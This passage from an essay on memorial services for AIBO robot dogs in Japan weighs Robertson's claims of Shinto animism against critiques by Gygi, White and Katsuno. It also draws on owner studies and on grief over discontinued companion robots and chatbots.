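She doesn't explain what this has to do with reincarnation. Presumably, if robots become ordinary members of the household, more people will grow attached to one and have to face losing it. That is a reasonable basis for expecting more mourning, but not more belief in reincarnation, since people can mourn a robot without believing it will be reincarnated. She also wasn't recommending the plan. Shibe and Tebble report that in the book she finds similarities between the plan and right-wing wartime propaganda, and concludes that the plan uses advanced technology to reinforce patriarchal values.

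She also doubted that the robots were ready. She told White that most robots for non-military consumers were one-off prototypes, and that companies heavily edit and speed up their videos. SAPIENS's *Is Robot Empathy a Trap?* (2018), a podcast on which she appeared, reported that low-paid guest workers from countries such as Indonesia, rather than robots, were doing the caring in Japan.

In the chapter's last sentence, Robertson finds it "not implausible to imagine" that burials of people with robots will become as popular as joint funerals for people and their pets. She had some grounds for this. Some families already shared their graves with pets, and a website had begun to offer robot funerals in 2014 because so many owners regarded their robots as family. She also cites Duteil-Ogata on newer customs, such as small accessories made from a dead person's ashes, in which emotional bonds matter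 more than rules about who belongs to the family. A robot might therefore be accepted into a family grave because its owners were attached to it, even though it could never qualify by descent.

There seem to be no published reports, though, of anyone sharing a grave with a robot since Robertson wrote. The AIBO services do not lead to shared burials either, because a robot that A-FUN has taken apart for parts to use in other AIBOs can no longer be buried.

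Most of the owners whom Kamino and colleagues interviewed, many of them older people, worried about what would happen to their robots after their own deaths. Three friends with aibos had promised to look after each other's. A woman with RoBoHoNs, small humanoids that also work as mobile phones, preferred to return them to the manufacturer, Sharp, because they held personal information. She was sad to think that other people might treat such robots as bulky waste. A LOVOT owner had asked about this before she bought hers, and it helped her decide that she could return it to the company, which she trusted not to mistreat it. These owners mostly wanted someone to take care of the robot after they died, which a shared grave would not provide.

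## Whether the services show that people think robots are alive

At Kōfuku-ji, Ōi chants to comfort the robots' spirits and then frees them from their bodies, which seems to suggest that the people in the temple believe the robots were alive. Robertson had drawn a similar conclusion about Japan in general in a 2010 article, where she wrote that robots "are living things within the Shinto universe", partly because *inochi*, the Japanese word for life, can also mean the essential quality of a made object such as a puppet. The anthropologist Fabio Gygi quotes this passage in *Robot Companions* and complains that nearly identical ones appear in her 2007 and 2014 articles.

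### Gygi's objection to ancient animism

Gygi first objects that Robertson treats Shinto as a belief that has continued unbroken since antiquity, although scholars know very little about early Shinto. The historian Kuroda Toshio called it a "ghost image". Gygi traces the picture of a peaceful nature religion in which all beings are equal to the "spiritual intellectuals" of the 1970s to 1990s, a loose group of folklorists, anthropologists and other writers who wanted to connect Japanese identity with an original Japanese religion. One of them, Umehara Takeshi, dated the belief in tree spirits to the Jōmon period, which ended around 250 BC. Inken Prohl, a scholar of religion who examined these writings, thought it "highly improbable" that the ancient Japanese had a belief system that "animistic" would accurately describe.

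Gygi also objects that scholars who derive a modern "techno-animism" from ancient belief repeat the branding of Japan as a "robot kingdom", which government and industry promote. Robertson is an odd target for this charge because she criticises the government's plans for robots, though she could still lend support to the history behind them. White and Katsuno accept the general criticism of "Japanese animism" but read Robertson more generously, as showing how roboticists today project animism back onto the past.

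Gygi's best evidence comes from the factory robots. Robertson mentions in a note that Shinto priests consecrated Japan's first industrial robots, but not what happened afterwards. Gygi found that in an article by Robert Geraci, who himself believed that Shinto makes robots sacred to the Japanese. Factories dropped the ceremonies as they installed more robots and the novelty wore off. If people had held the ceremonies because they believed every robot contains *kami*, later robots would have needed them too.

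A factory might give up a ceremony to save time without anyone changing their beliefs. Novelty also explains the AIBO services less well, because they have continued for more than ten years and the robots on the altar are old models that their owners have known for a long time.

Robertson's 2018 chapter avoids part of this criticism. Gygi says Robertson's earlier articles credit Shinto alone, whereas the chapter relies heavily on Buddhist ideas about objects and on the way temples adapt their rites. But Robertson still calls Shinto "the native animistic belief system" and refers in her conclusion to "the tenacity of the animistic thinking central to Shinto". She offers no new historical evidence for either phrase, so Gygi's historical objection still applies.

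### How an object comes to seem alive

Gygi accepts that objects can seem alive to people, but denies that this follows from a general belief that things are alive. He looks instead at what people do with particular objects. A calligrapher's brush or a swordsman's sword can feel like part of the body, so that the user's life seems to extend into it. An object can also seem alive when it doesn't do what its user wants. A driver whose car breaks down may suspect it of malice without believing that cars have intentions.

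Ritual can do something similar with Buddhist statues. Priests consecrate a statue by "opening" its eyes, after which worshippers treat it as a real presence of the Buddha, though they still don't expect it to move. According to a story set in 1082, the priest Eikan was walking around an altar in worship when its statue of the Buddha Amida stepped down, joined him and told him he was slow. Eikan stopped in astonishment. The story would have no point if people took it for granted that statues were alive.

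Gygi's discussion of AIBO draws on the fieldwork of Kubo Akinori, an anthropologist who attended owners' gatherings. At one gathering, an AIBO walked up to a paper screen, stopped, looked around and pushed its head through it. Its owner ran to free it while the others laughed and worried. An engineer would say that the sensors had failed to register the screen, but the owner attributed the accident to the robot's reckless personality. Kubo thinks that if nobody had come running, the same movement would have looked like a malfunction. AIBO also failed to respond to some people's voices because of their pitch, so it could seem to dislike them when it ignored their requests to shake hands.

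The AIBO owners in Kubo's study found the robot an "enigmatic existence" and did not say that it had *inochi*, the word on which Robertson relied in 2010. This bears directly on her claim because the owners lived with robots and were fond of them. However, in the earlier article *Technology as Mediation* (2007), Kubo attributes AIBO's place in the family both to cultural conventions and to the unpredictable way its artificial intelligence behaved in ordinary homes.

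### Artificial and alive at the same time

White and Katsuno think that scholars who ask whether the Japanese believe robots are alive have misunderstood what people enjoy about robots. The priests and robot users they met knew that a living robot was a contradiction and found it amusing. When the anthropologists tried to resolve the contradiction, the priests and users laughed. White and Katsuno concluded that these people deliberately think of robots as both "artificial" and "alive", and that people learn to do this with practice.

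Robot makers try to cultivate the same capacity. Japanese engineers speak of *seimeikan*, a "sense of life", as something to design into a product. AIBO's designers wanted the robot to look natural when it moved, but also to surprise and charm its owner. Fujimoto Yoshihide, who worked on Sony's newer aibo, called the sense of life the key to finding out what kind of robot can join a family. Companies then use what they learn from owners' responses in the next model. If White and Katsuno are right, some of what looks like an old Japanese attitude to objects is a response that companies have worked to produce since the 1990s.

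White and Katsuno's account explains why the same person can call a robot a machine and pray for its spirit. But they go further than the evidence when they suggest that AIBO could be both artificial and alive "in feeling and in fact", because people's enjoyment of an idea is not evidence that it is true. Their main witnesses are also unusual, and few ordinary owners appear in the article. Ōi reads Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and books on quantum theory, and the others include a media technology consultant and a priest who has written a book about pet memorials.

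A more ordinary owner says much the same in *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, a Stanford master's thesis (Gray, 2026). He is a man of retirement age in Tokyo who bought a LOVOT during the pandemic and was unsure at first whether he could go on loving it. Four years later he could not imagine life without it. When Gray asked whether the robot had a heart or soul, he answered "I feel it", but added that it was a heart "created by the computer". He is an ambassador for Robot Friendly, a scheme that encourages shops and cafés to admit robots, so he is not a typical customer either.

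### What the priest and the repairer say

Much of the prayer Ōi wrote for the second AIBO service, in 2015, concerns technology in general. He recalls the industrial revolution, Wiener's cybernetics, and inventions such as dynamite that first helped people and later made them suffer. He then says there is "no difference between inanimate and animate objects", and that they appear separate only because people observe them shallowly.

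Taken literally, this view means AIBO is no more alive than the altar it stands on. Ōi put it more simply to Suzuki in 2018: "All things have a bit of soul." A service based on that view honours the robot as one thing among many, as the needle services honour needles, and not for anything special about robots.

The prayer ends by asking that the feeling of those present reach AIBO "and the spirit seemingly within the machine". White and Katsuno chose "seemingly" to translate *aru de arō*, a phrase that leaves open whether AIBO has a spirit. They report that Ōi also understood AIBO as a simulation of life. He had learned in his training that mountains, rivers, grasses and trees all have Buddha-nature, but he says he could not grasp this until AIBO made him feel it. For him, at least, the doctrine is a meaningful part of the rite, which supports Robertson's emphasis on Buddhism.

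Ōi's prayer also supports Robertson in a way that Gygi would find less welcome. It describes the feeling that all things are connected as a "sensibility particular to Japanese" that could save civilisation. Gygi could reply that this shows how widely the idea had spread by 2015, but not how old it is.

Norimatsu's statements are harder to interpret. He told Suzuki that he feels the robot dogs have souls, yet he wants the funeral to return those souls to the owners. A soul that can go back to the owner sounds like something the owner gave the robot, much as Gygi's calligrapher lends life to a brush. Norimatsu's remark that a repaired AIBO "moves on the combined hearts of owners" suggests the same. Hsu, in *Robot Funerals Reflect Our Humanity*, describes the first service differently, saying that the robots' owners had died and the priest prayed for the souls to rejoin them. In that case the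 souls would be separate beings that could go to their dead owners. Hsu's version cannot be true of all the services, because many later donors were alive and wrote letters.

White and Katsuno asked Matsunaga, the media consultant, and Ukai, the priest who writes about pet memorials, whether things such as robots, cars, guitars and sewing needles have *tamashii*, or spirit. Ukai believed that they did. Matsunaga agreed, but later explained that the logic was very simple: "it's because I want to think so". Matsunaga added that the strong feeling creates a story, which draws in other people. Matsunaga was unusually frank about having chosen a belief, and this answer is quite different from Ukai's, although a survey would have counted both as a "yes".

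### What owners wrote about AIBO

The largest body of evidence about owners predates the services by more than a decade. Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003), in *Hardware companions?*, analysed 6,438 messages from online AIBO forums, whose writers were not answering researchers' questions. They sorted the messages by the kinds of qualities the writers attributed to the robot. Melson, Kahn and colleagues (2009), in *Robotic Pets in Human Lives*, later gave the number of owners as 182.

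| What forum members attributed to AIBO | Share of members |
|---|---|
| Technological qualities | 75% |
| Mental states | 60% |
| Social rapport | 59% |
| Life-like qualities | 49% |
| Moral standing | 12% |

The last figure comes from *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), which quotes the study. Moral standing here means, for example, that AIBO deserves respect, has rights or can be held responsible for what it does.

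The first and fourth rows add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least 24 per cent of members must have described AIBO as both technology and life-like. This overlap fits White and Katsuno's account well and comes from a much larger group than theirs. Hsu reports the 75 per cent as the share of owners who considered AIBO more than a machine, which is nearly the opposite of what the category measured.

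More forum members attributed mental states to AIBO than life-like qualities, so people can evidently talk about what a robot wants or feels without treating it as alive. They may not mean such talk literally, and someone might write that AIBO is in a bad mood the way a driver blames the car. The forum members were also enthusiasts, and those who never mentioned moral standing may not have thought about it.

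Owners also went beyond what Sony had told them about the robot. White and Katsuno cite a 2018 paper on AIBO mortuary rites in which Elena Knox and Katsumi Watanabe point out that neither the engineers nor Sony's advertisements identified the original AIBO as a dog. Owners and journalists did, and their view influenced later designs. Kubo similarly found that Sony expected customers to admire advanced technology in their living rooms, but owners preferred to dress their robots up, make them dance and take them to meet other AIBOs.

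### Mourning robots and chatbots elsewhere

People outside Japan also mourn robots, which suggests that Japanese animism isn't necessary for it. The American soldiers' robot funerals are one example, and Hsu found one described on Reddit that included a 21-gun salute. In *I don't Want You to Die* (2025), Yang, Ma and colleagues studied the shutdown of Moxie, a small robot that the American company Embodied sold as a companion for children. Videos on social media showed children sobbing and begging someone to save it. Children may be confused about what a robot is, but Yang and colleagues also cite adults who publicly mourned the home robots Jibo and Kuri and the Mars rover Opportunity while accepting that they were artificial. The researchers showed clips of the Moxie children to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible. They named the company most often, and many wanted robots that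 would keep working without its servers. They were almost evenly divided on whether the service should have to continue.

Users of chatbots, which have no body to bury, have reacted in similar ways. Hamada and Gu describe research on two changes, the removal of erotic role-play from the companion chatbot Replika and OpenAI's introduction of GPT-5. Across 54,861 posts and seven surveys, users responded more negatively after the changes, spoke more of loss and demanded the old version back. Some of this may be ordinary annoyance at a worse product. Still, these reactions and the robot cases together make it unlikely that a specifically Japanese belief explains the grief. Such a belief could help explain why owners in Japan turn to a priest. Karl MacDorman, a robotics researcher, told Hsu that Shinto and Buddhism have shaped attitudes to robots there, even though most Japanese people probably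 don't believe either religion is literally true.

### Family, spirit, duty and rights

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several kinds of status as one. An owner can consider a robot a member of the family, think it has a spirit, feel a moral duty towards it or want the law to give it rights. An owner can do any one of these without the others, and without thinking the robot is alive.

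The evidence most strongly supports the view that people see robots as family members. *Carving Up Participation* quotes an AIBO owner from a New York Times report who compared getting the robot to having a new baby, "because we had to raise it". The owner's reason is the work of raising the robot, not what it is made of. Robot Friendly extends robots' status as family beyond the home. Since 2020 it has given participating businesses a blue sticker to show that customers can bring their robots in. Its founder, Tomomi Ota, who has lived with a Pepper humanoid since 2014, calls people like herself "Robot Partners" rather than owners.

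Fewer people clearly attribute a spirit to robots, and they mean different things by it. Ōi attributes a soul to everything, Norimatsu connects a robot's soul to its owner, and Matsunaga admits to wanting robots to have one.

The evidence that people feel a moral duty to robots is weaker still. Most AIBO owners did not seem to grant their robots much moral standing, however attached they were, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*. Peter Kahn, a researcher on the forum study, feared that children would learn less from such a "partially moral" relationship than from one with a real animal, whose needs teach them that their own wishes do not always come first. A-FUN's technicians did feel that they owed the donated robots a prayer, but they may have owed it to the owners instead. Philosophers distinguish a direct duty to a thing from an indirect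 duty, which depends on how treating the thing badly would affect people, and a funeral can satisfy either.

Legal rights have the least to do with what happens at the temple. In "Human Rights vs Robot Rights" (2014), Robertson argued, by Gygi's account, that people in Japan understand robots built there by Japanese engineers as Japanese. Gygi warns that techno-animism could then help justify giving citizenship to a familiar robot before an unfamiliar human foreigner. Legislators could do this without thinking the robot was alive. *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* points out that the law once gave ships formal legal status because it was needed.
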